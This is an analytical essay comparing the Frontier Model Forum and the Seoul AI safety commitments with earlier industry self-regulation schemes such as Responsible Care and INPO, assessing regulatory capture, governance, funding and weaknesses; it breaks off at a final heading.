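# The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul AI Safety Commitments Compared with Earlier Industry-Backed Regimes

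## What the Forum and the Seoul commitments are, and what capture means

The Frontier Model Forum and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary arrangements through which developers of advanced artificial intelligence have said they will manage its most severe risks. The Forum is a non-profit body that four AI companies founded in July 2023. The Seoul commitments are eight promises that sixteen companies made in May 2024 at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Four more companies signed in February 2025. Both arrangements cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. The worry is that such a model might, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into important computer networks, or that people might lose control of it.

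No law requires a company to join the Forum or sign the Seoul commitments, and the Seoul text contains no penalty for breaking them. Both are therefore forms of self-regulation, in which an industry writes, applies or enforces rules for its own members. Other industries have tried this before, and their record is probably the best evidence of how these two schemes will turn out. Critics of self-regulation are often quick to allege "capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself. They are sometimes right, but rules can also fail for more ordinary reasons, and showing that takes different evidence from showing capture.

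### The Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, the same month that AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, lists four objectives. The Forum would advance research on AI safety, including independent and standardised tests of models. It would also identify best practices for building and releasing models, share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer.

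The last of these has since dropped out. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the Forum now has three mandates: best practices and support for standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing. It focuses on threats to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations and business leagues. Its members fund it and fill its board.

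The Frontier Model Forum does useful work, mostly writing, but very little of it constrains anyone. Its *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects such as red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and the design of biosafety tests. The Forum says it does not lobby, though it answers US agencies' requests for comment and testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and worrying new capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

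The closest thing to a rule is the Forum's entrance requirement. Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, support outside research and evaluation, and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

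Only Amazon and Meta have joined the Forum since it was founded. They joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments appeared, and the Forum has announced no new member since. All six members are American. The Forum has loosened its definition of a frontier model, so the definition is not what keeps membership small. In 2023 a model had to exceed the most advanced existing models, which almost no model does for long. Now it has to outperform every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, so a company somewhat less than a year behind the leaders can still qualify. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that three of the four founders are planning a separate standards body modelled on the American brokerage industry's own regulator.

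### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the first AI safety summit, held by Britain at Bletchley Park six months before. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), named sixteen companies, nine of them American. Four more names were quietly added in an update to a British government web page, which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, spotted on 7 February 2025.

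| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| France | Mistral AI | none |

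All six members of the Forum are signatories, and fourteen signatories are not members of the Forum.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups eight commitments under three outcomes. In plain words, the signatories promise the following.

Outcome 1, on finding and managing risks:

- I. To assess the risks of their frontier models across the models' whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
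- II. To set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose them, and to watch how close a model comes.
- III. To say how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).
- IV. To lay down what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk down.
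- V. To keep investing in their ability to do all this, and to take account of new science and standards.

Outcome 2, on accountability:

- VI. To adhere to commitments I to V, and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company for doing so.

Outcome 3, on transparency:

- VII. To tell the public how they are carrying out the rest. They may hold back whatever would add to the danger, or would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Trusted actors, such as their home governments, should get the withheld detail all the same.
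- VIII. To explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging the risks, the company's policy and the company's adherence to it.

Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which left the four late signatories three days. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, records that the commitments drew on frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The two governments were therefore asking the rest of the industry to do what three of its leading firms already did.

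The commitments leave the companies a great deal of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and weighs its commercial secrets against the public's interest in knowing. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. Outcome 2 is about accountability, but commitment VI concerns the company's internal governance, and the text names no outside body to which a company must answer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments by AI laboratories have "the weakest institutional design" of the arrangements it compares, because the laboratories define safety, test themselves against their own definition and then interpret the results.

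That description of the text is fair but not quite complete. A signatory that changes its approach has to say so publicly and give reasons. Under the definitions at the end, it should also be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, which rules out thresholds too vague to test. Outsiders can use these clauses to hold a company to its commitments, provided they can find out what happened.

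### Neither is a treaty

Governments also signed their own documents at the summit, and these are easy to confuse with the companies' commitments. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It is a general statement about cooperation on AI. The next day, 27 nations and the EU agreed a ministerial statement that included an ambition to develop shared risk thresholds, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. China agreed to neither document, but the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments.

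The Seoul commitments are international only in the sense that two governments convened the signatories, which have their headquarters in six countries. No state took on a duty under them, so the signatures of Zhipu.ai and Google do not bind China or the United States. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, lists the text as a proposal by a private company, although governments announced it and a government website hosts it. The Forum is even less international. It is an American association of American companies that sell their products around the world, and its founders offered to contribute its work to discussions at the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich countries.

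Who convened the companies matters because it determines who can call them back to account for themselves. Governments could do this for the Seoul commitments, but they have no permanent office for it, and the country hosting the next summit supplies the secretariat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a set of proposals for AI institutions, recommends a permanent secretariat, which could follow up with the companies between summits. The Forum has the continuity that the summits lack, but it works for its members. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, said at the time of Seoul that the Forum looked forward to helping put the commitments into practice. It has since published papers on what a safety framework should contain and how to set thresholds.

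Several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments thought more would be needed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in the UK government's press release that other regulatory measures would have to accompany this "voluntary commitment". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called the promises a foundation for domestic regulation. When Computer Weekly suggested to the British technology department that mandatory commitments might be needed, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

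### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture starts with the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Because the state can coerce people and companies cannot, an industry with enough political influence will try to use the state's power, above all to keep new rivals out. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

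One of Stigler's test cases was the weight limits that American states had put on trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. If interests drove the rules, limits should have been looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so that trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads were good. In Stigler's regression across 48 states, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. The link was plainer in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

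This style of argument can make almost any rule look like capture, because almost any rule makes somebody better off, and one can then conclude that the winners must have arranged it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, made this criticism of much of the research that followed Stigler. They proposed a stricter definition, in which capture happens when regulation, in law or in application, repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

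Anyone who alleges capture should then be able to do the following:

- state what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to bring the shift about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most accusations fall down on the last item. A motive is not enough, and neither is a benefit.

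Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the definition exceptionally demanding because people so rarely agree on what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss concede that their test may miss real cases. A looser definition looks worse, though, because a term that covers every disappointment does little to distinguish one failed scheme from another. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US drug regulator, found that interest groups were more inclined to call a rule captured when they had not got their way. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes that when regulation fails to prevent a disaster, people tend to infer that capture was the cause.

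AI looks like a field where capture could happen easily. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual reasons: the technology changes fast, the companies know far more about it than their regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise go to the people who have it, and those people work for the companies. These are good reasons to be on guard, but they show only that capture could happen, and the test requires evidence that it has.

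Capture is also hard to apply to self-regulation, because a body that an industry founded, pays for and runs never had a public mandate for the industry to divert it from. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, defines self-regulation as a system in which participants set the standards themselves and enforcement rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies, with no government action. The Forum is one of its reference cases.

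An industry can also achieve capture by forestalling a public rule that might otherwise have existed. The classic text on this is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, to a railway president who wanted to be rid of the new federal railway commission. Olney advised keeping the commission because it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while supervising them almost only in name. A voluntary pledge could serve the same purpose more cheaply if companies used it to persuade legislators that no law was necessary. Carpenter and Moss also quote the letter, but warn that it is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected of the commission, not of how the commission later behaved.

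### Weakened rules, closed markets and plain weakness

Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases where an industry makes rules, or their enforcement, less strict than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. In their concluding chapter, they judge that this is probably now far more common than industry efforts to get more regulation. For the Seoul commitments, the evidence would have to come from the drafting. It would consist of an earlier and firmer version of a clause, a record of companies asking to soften it, and a final text that gave them what they asked for. The words "as appropriate" could have come from such a negotiation, but they could equally have come from a civil servant who wanted sixteen companies to sign quickly. For the Forum, the evidence would be that companies cited their membership as a reason to drop or dilute a bill, and that legislators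 then did so.

Entry-barrier capture, the kind that interested Stigler, works through rules that are too strict. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the public about $5 billion a year. The refiners could have asked for cash instead, but they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. A quota held by existing firms avoided this problem. The equivalent worry in AI is that large developers might press for expensive safety requirements that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot.

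To show capture, a critic has to show that the requirement does too little for safety to justify its cost and that the incumbents pushed for it, as well as that the burden falls hardest on small firms. The uneven burden is not enough because such a rule may still do the public good on balance. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), from the Conversable Economist, recounts how the economist Sam Peltzman made this point about drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010, both of which imposed costs that big firms bear more easily. Neither the Forum nor the Seoul commitments can currently close a market, since a developer that stays outside both can still sell its models. The danger would become real if a legislature or a large customer made membership, or a standard that the members wrote, a condition of doing business.

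A weak regime changes behaviour little, whether or not anybody intended that. (Carpenter and Moss use "weak capture" differently, to mean real capture that leaves a regulation still worth having.) Showing that a regime is weak requires comparing what companies did with what they would have done anyway, but it does not require proving intent. Showing that it is weak but not captured also requires a plausible innocent cause and a search of the record that finds no industry pressure.

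By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Three of the twelve, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had theirs before the summit, so the pledge did not prompt those, though it may have prompted some of the others. The remaining eight companies had not published a framework, which was the most easily checked of their promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that all three Chinese signatories were among them. This is good evidence that the commitments are weak, but hardly evidence of capture, since a deadline with no penalty and no permanent office behind it could produce the same result even if no company had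 ever asked for a softer text.

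## Choosing the precedents and setting the tests

Whether twelve safety frameworks from twenty signatories is a bad result depends partly on what other industries have achieved with similar promises. But it is easy to pick precedents that favor one side. A critic of self-regulation can list schemes that ended in scandal, and a trade association can cite American nuclear power, the usual success story. Both would be choosing cases by their outcomes, which makes it very hard to learn why some schemes worked and others did not.

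### Choosing regimes without choosing the answer

It is fairer to choose regimes by features they had whether or not they worked. Three rules suit the Forum and the Seoul commitments:

- The industry wrote the rules or ran the scheme.
- The scheme crossed borders or had a close counterpart abroad, since AI developers sell the same models in many countries.
- Somebody measured outcomes, such as accidents, emissions or losses, and did not merely count members.

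Measurement matters because a scheme's stated purpose is poor evidence of its effect. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King complain that research on self-regulation often commits "bad functionalism", in which a scholar sees an institution, thinks of a problem it might solve and infers that it exists to solve it, without comparing conditions before and after. Researchers could easily make the same mistake about a pledge on AI safety.

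Five regimes serve as the main precedents:

- Responsible Care is a health, safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989, and chemical associations abroad run their own versions. Researchers have compared its members' toxic emissions with those of other firms.
- The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a body that American nuclear operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It has a worldwide sister association, and plant safety records show how its members have done.
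- Basel II is a 2004 international agreement on bank capital that let large banks use their own risk models to work out how much capital they needed. The financial crisis of 2008 was an early test.
- Ship classification societies are private bodies that write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them, for fees that shipowners pay. Port inspectors' records of detained ships give a measure of their work.
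- The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American stockbrokers. It is a delegated regulator, meaning an industry-run body whose powers come from law and which a public agency supervises. Canada has a similar body, and FINRA's disciplinary records are public.

These rules have drawbacks. They exclude the lobster fisheries of New England, where fishermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who takes too many lobsters. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) counts such communities among the successes, but they are purely local. The regimes that researchers measure are probably also unrepresentative, since a large scheme created after a disaster attracts more study than a small one that fails with little publicity. Basel II is a borderline case because public officials wrote it, and it qualifies only because the banks ran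 the calculations.

The five precedents are useful because their outcomes differed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls commercial nuclear power "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation". Responsible Care's members, by contrast, cut their emissions no faster than other chemical firms during the programme's early years. Both schemes followed a notorious accident and were run by their own industries, so neither fact can explain the difference.

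### Why self-regulation breaks down

Companies in one industry often share a reputation. Barnett and King cite a study in which one company's drug recall lowered the share prices of fifty rivals by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After Three Mile Island, INPO's founding chairman concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

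Companies that share a reputation have a reason to regulate themselves together, but each also has a reason to let the others do the work. If a safety programme makes the public trust the whole industry, a company that spent nothing on safety gains as much trust as one that spent a great deal. Economists call this free riding, and it can make a programme fail if enough companies stay out.

Companies that join an industry programme can be a bigger problem than those that stay out. Membership is most useful to firms with something to hide, so a programme that cannot screen or expel members tends to attract them, a problem known as adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after a firm joins, when it stops making the effort because it is already a member. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how such a programme can become a "smoke screen". Without the programme,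 firms would respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders could learn something from those differences. When every firm adopts the same code, the good ones are harder to identify.

Lenox sorts firms into four groups by whether they join and whether they improve. Leaders do both, and laggards join without improving. Free riders do neither, and loners improve without joining, sometimes because membership would associate them with poor performers. A Seoul signatory that has published no framework looks like a laggard, although it may have stopped building frontier models and have little to report.

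Scholars disagree about whether a programme needs formal penalties to keep laggards out. Some think it does, while others think that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and the exchange of good practice can achieve much of the same effect. King and Lenox tested these views on Responsible Care, which held thousands of meetings a year but had never expelled a member for failing to meet its requirements. A board member of the trade association called its method a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The results supported the view that formal penalties are needed.

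Lenox also reports a comparison of four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members. With just four programmes, something else could explain the pattern, but this comparison is still the most direct evidence available on the effects of expulsion.

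A scheme's survival is limited evidence that its members follow it. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data from the chemical industry to examine why firms stay in a programme that others exploit. The evidence suggested that they stay to preserve an institution that benefits the whole industry, rather than for benefits reserved for members. A scheme can therefore last for years because a few large firms find it useful, whatever the other members do.

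Mattli and Woods argue in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009) that small groups of powerful firms can capture regulation anywhere, but most easily at the global level. In their account, rules serve a wider public only when two conditions are both met. The body that makes the rules must let outsiders take part and see how it reaches decisions, and people outside the industry who understand what is at stake and have the means to fight for it must keep up the pressure over time.

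The industry still gets its way in an open forum if nobody else is organised, because only the industry turns up. An organised public that faces a closed forum will most likely win a few concessions. The need for outside pressure is a problem for AI safety because a catastrophe would hurt almost everybody, and such a large group is very hard to organise.

### Five tests and three grades

This research suggests five questions to ask about any industry-backed regime: who governs it, who sets the threshold of danger, who reports, who checks, and what a company loses by leaving. A regime can score 0, 1 or 2 on each question.

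| Test | 0: the company decides alone | 1: outsiders give advice or can see | 2: outsiders decide or can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Member companies fill the board and write the rules | Outsiders advise, or the body publishes its decisions and reasons | Independent people can outvote the members, or a public agency can overrule them |
| Who sets the threshold | Each company sets its own and can move it | The company consults outsiders, or publishes a threshold precise enough to criticise | An outside body sets the threshold or has to approve it |
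| Who reports | The company chooses what to disclose, and when | The company reports publicly on an agreed list of matters | Outsiders can demand information or collect it themselves |
| Who checks | The company assesses itself | Outsiders see evidence at the company's invitation | Outsiders choose what to inspect and can report what they find |
| What leaving costs | The company can leave or rewrite its promise without explanation | The company has to announce the change publicly and give reasons | Outsiders can impose a penalty or stop the company doing business |

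An outsider here is someone the company neither employs nor can dismiss. Rival companies count as outsiders if they have real power over a member, except on the question of who governs, because a board of rivals is still an industry governing itself.

The scale was made for this comparison and no regulator uses it, but most of the tests have support elsewhere. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* is an open letter to the bodies that write voluntary standards for companies, chiefly on climate. According to the World Resources Institute's *WRI Welcomes New Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* (2026), more than forty organisations and experts have backed it.

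Under the letter's principles, no interest group should dominate a standards body, and companies should have no hand in choosing the people who represent everyone else. On climate, scientific evidence should take precedence over what most participants would prefer. The principles also call for assessors who do not sell services to the companies they assess, and who listen to workers and affected communities as well as to the company. These principles correspond fairly closely to the tests on governing, thresholds, reporting and checking. None of them covers what a company should lose by withdrawing, so the case for that test rests on the research into expulsion.

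Adding up the grades to rank the regimes out of ten would be a mistake, because the tests are not interchangeable. Suppose outside inspectors can go anywhere in a company and publish what they find, but the company sets its own threshold and can raise it just before they arrive. The excellent grade for inspection does nothing to make up for the zero on thresholds. The step from 0 to 1 is also not necessarily the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Letting outsiders see a promise may achieve very little, or it may achieve most of what a penalty would if customers care enough.

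A high grade can even be a bad sign, because a severe penalty for leaving endangers smaller rivals when the largest developers govern the regime. Separate grades show this danger, whereas a total score would rank such a regime above a club that anyone can leave freely.

The grades describe formal powers, which a regime may never use. Responsible Care's stated policy was to revoke the membership of companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did so in its first decade. Each grade therefore needs to be read alongside what the regime did.

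### Whether old industries are a guide to AI

AI differs from chemicals and nuclear power in some obvious ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, private companies play a large role in research, people disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and unpredictable. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts and warnings, and researchers can also learn from finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

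This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it only partly supports using that history to forecast. Predicting how the Forum or the Seoul commitments will turn out requires the relevant conditions to be similar. Four differences matter most, and they do not all support the same prediction.

AI has few leading firms, which ought to make self-regulation easier. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups are more likely to have one or two members who value the common good enough to contribute more than their share. Responsible Care covered about 180 companies, while the Forum has six members and the Seoul commitments have twenty signatories. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that a major AI accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did to nuclear power's.

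A small group can reach an agreement more easily, but it is also harder to discipline. Lenox thought that Responsible Care would probably have collapsed if its leading firms, such as Dow and DuPont, had left. Most of the Forum's members are just as important to it, so a threat to expel one would be hard to believe. Nuclear operators also had less reason to quarrel, since in 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for one another's customers. AI developers compete constantly, which makes an agreement among them harder to keep.

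The best argument for letting companies regulate themselves first is that the technology changes quickly, and a rule that takes a legislature years to pass may be out of date when it takes effect. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models, but could build the infrastructure that formal regulation would later need. On that view, a scheme with low grades might be a reasonable start.

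Earlier schemes improved slowly. Responsible Care began without effective outside inspection. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* recounts that, according to a federal government report, King and Lenox's research directly helped the programme fulfil its promise. That research appeared more than ten years after the programme began. Unlike chemical plants, frontier models would change beyond recognition in that time. That speed of change strengthens the case for starting with self-regulation but weakens the case for waiting to see whether it matures.

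Harms that come without warning mostly put the two AI schemes at a disadvantage. Serious outside oversight has usually followed a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of American drug approval, which became compulsory only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Barnett and King likewise treat a crisis as the event that persuades rivals to cooperate. The AI industry has not yet had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, so it lacks that push, and if its first major accident is bad enough, the lesson will come too late. Researchers could use yearly records of chemical emissions to tell whether Responsible Care was working, but a small risk of catastrophe may leave no record until the catastrophe happens.

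American aviation is the one encouraging exception. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential until the federal government made them safer. AI companies that want hospitals and banks to rely on their models might come to a similar view. Even in aviation, though, standards rose sharply only after accidents such as the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon.

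Governments' dependence on company expertise is the least important difference, because earlier regulators depended on it too. Basel II, for example, relied on banks' own models because the banks knew their risks best. Some writers take this dependence as a reason to avoid a public regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI companies could capture a central agency, and that lawyers, doctors, universities and other groups whose income AI threatens could also put pressure on it.

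That is a fair warning about public agencies, but it does little to support the case for voluntary schemes, because a private body without legal powers depends on the same companies for information and cannot force them to provide it. If anything, the old regimes make self-regulation of AI look easier than it will be, since chemical and nuclear companies also had federal regulators watching them.

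### How AI companies influence policy

The best early evidence on how AI companies use their advantages comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They conducted 17 interviews, mostly with Americans, in January and February 2024, a few months before the Seoul summit. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from civil society, including three in the EU and one in Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

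| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or would never come. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought barriers to entry did not matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

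Two of the findings apply directly to the Seoul commitments. Some interviewees saw voluntary promises as a way to set the agenda, because a company that publishes its own safety policy gives legislators a ready-made draft. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies like their existing practices to become the rule, since they then have no new costs while competitors have to catch up. The Seoul text borrows from three leading developers, which fits that suggestion but fits equally well with a government looking for the best available model. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

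The study did not use a random sample, and its counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much effect it had. The researchers also did not consider cases in which the industry's influence benefited the public.

Later work used public records. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined testimony from six US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024 for industry influence on how legislators understood the technology. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, including 16 from the months around the Seoul summit. They counted 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

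These numbers are less alarming than they sound. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they also say that their study does not measure how much of it there is. Their definition is broad enough to include a company simply disregarding existing law. That may be worse than capture, but it is different, because the company has broken the rule without changing it. The two readers of each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, so the final labels depended a good deal on later discussion. The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 they sampled systematically from Reuters.

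## Who controls the Forum

As an American non-profit, the Forum must file a public tax return that shows who appoints its board. This is better evidence of who controls the Forum than a count of newspaper mentions of lobbying, which is a poor guide to who controls any particular organisation.

### The board, the money and the missing advisers

The member companies control the Forum outright. The Forum's return for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced by Siviq, a database of non-profit filings, shows that there is one class of voting members, that each member can appoint one director, and that nobody outside the board has to approve its decisions. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the company directors as of December 2025.

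| Company | Director | Job at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director, Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief Responsible AI Officer |
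| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

At least four of the six work in policy or public affairs, as one would expect at a trade association. This is a little odd for a body that aims to advance a science, although the companies' technical staff take part in its working groups.

The tax return counts four of the five directors who then had a vote as independent, although all four worked for the founding companies. For the American tax authorities, a director is independent, roughly speaking, if the organisation itself does not pay him or her. The fifth voting director was Meserole, the Forum's executive director.

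The members also supply the money. They paid $2 million in dues in the first year, and the Forum spent just over half of it, including about $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. Revenue rose to $3 million in the 2025 financial year. The Forum does not publish what each company pays, but these totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 from four members in the first year and six in 2025. If so, the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if one member left, while the fee is trivial for any of the companies.

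*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter on standards bodies, calls for regular disclosure of how much each funder gives and on what conditions, and for a public register of the interests of everyone who governs. The Forum discloses less. It names its funders and gives its total income, and its directors declare their conflicts of interest every year to the Forum rather than to the public. In its first year it also had no whistleblower policy or audited accounts, though this may be excusable because it reported only one employee.

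A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must show evidence of its technical ability and safety record. The Forum does not state in its published criteria who judges this evidence, but since no outsider sits on the board, it must be either the existing members or staff who answer to them. That would give the members a way to keep rivals out, though there is no public evidence that they have used it. Mistral AI and xAI, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but are not in the Forum, and neither they nor the Forum seems to have said whether the two companies ever applied.

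The founders planned to give outsiders a voice. In the Frontier Model Forum's founding statement, *Our purpose*, they promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with people from a range of backgrounds, to help guide strategy. Three months later Reuters (2023) reported the same plan, still for the coming months. In 2024 the Forum wrote on its website that a global advisory board would include leaders from academia and civil society.

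The Frontier Model Forum has since removed that sentence from its description of its governance, and it lists no announcement of an advisory board among its news since July 2023. There may be an innocent reason, such as a tiny staff with more urgent work. But an advisory board was about the easiest concession the companies could have made, because advisers cannot outvote anybody.

### A trade association that does not lobby

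American law lets a trade association like the Forum lobby for its members without the limits that apply to charities. The Forum's rule against lobbying is therefore its own policy, and its board could presumably drop it.

The Forum's tax return is consistent with the policy. Its only entry on lobbying is a ticked box indicating that the Forum spent no more than $2,000 on it. However, the Forum sent five written responses to American agencies between September 2024 and March 2026, on subjects that included the security of AI agents and the government's AI Action Plan.

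On 4 June 2026 Meserole testified to a House of Representatives subcommittee on cybersecurity. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told members that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then made several recommendations:

- Policymakers should make existing channels for sharing information work better, rather than create entirely new ones.
- The government should clarify what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law.
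- It should also clarify when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to an agency.
- Any effort to protect critical infrastructure needs a parallel effort against the unauthorised copying of AI models.

This is advocacy in the ordinary sense of the word, though it is mild and names no bill. It is not lobbying under the federal disclosure statute, which exempts testimony to a committee and written answers to an agency's public request for comments. The Forum's statement that it does not lobby is therefore accurate, but the public could wrongly take it to mean that the Forum does no advocacy. The Forum's members can also do their own lobbying, and Google had its own witness on the same panel.

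At the same hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez called for rules with "real consequences" in place of voluntary pledges (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Meserole's advice to build on what exists tends to favor voluntary arrangements, at least for information sharing. That advice could be evidence of corrosive capture if legislators later cited it as a reason to weaken a bill. The hearing contains no sign of that, and the advice may well be right, because people can start using a channel they already trust sooner than one Congress has yet to design.

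### Papers and grants

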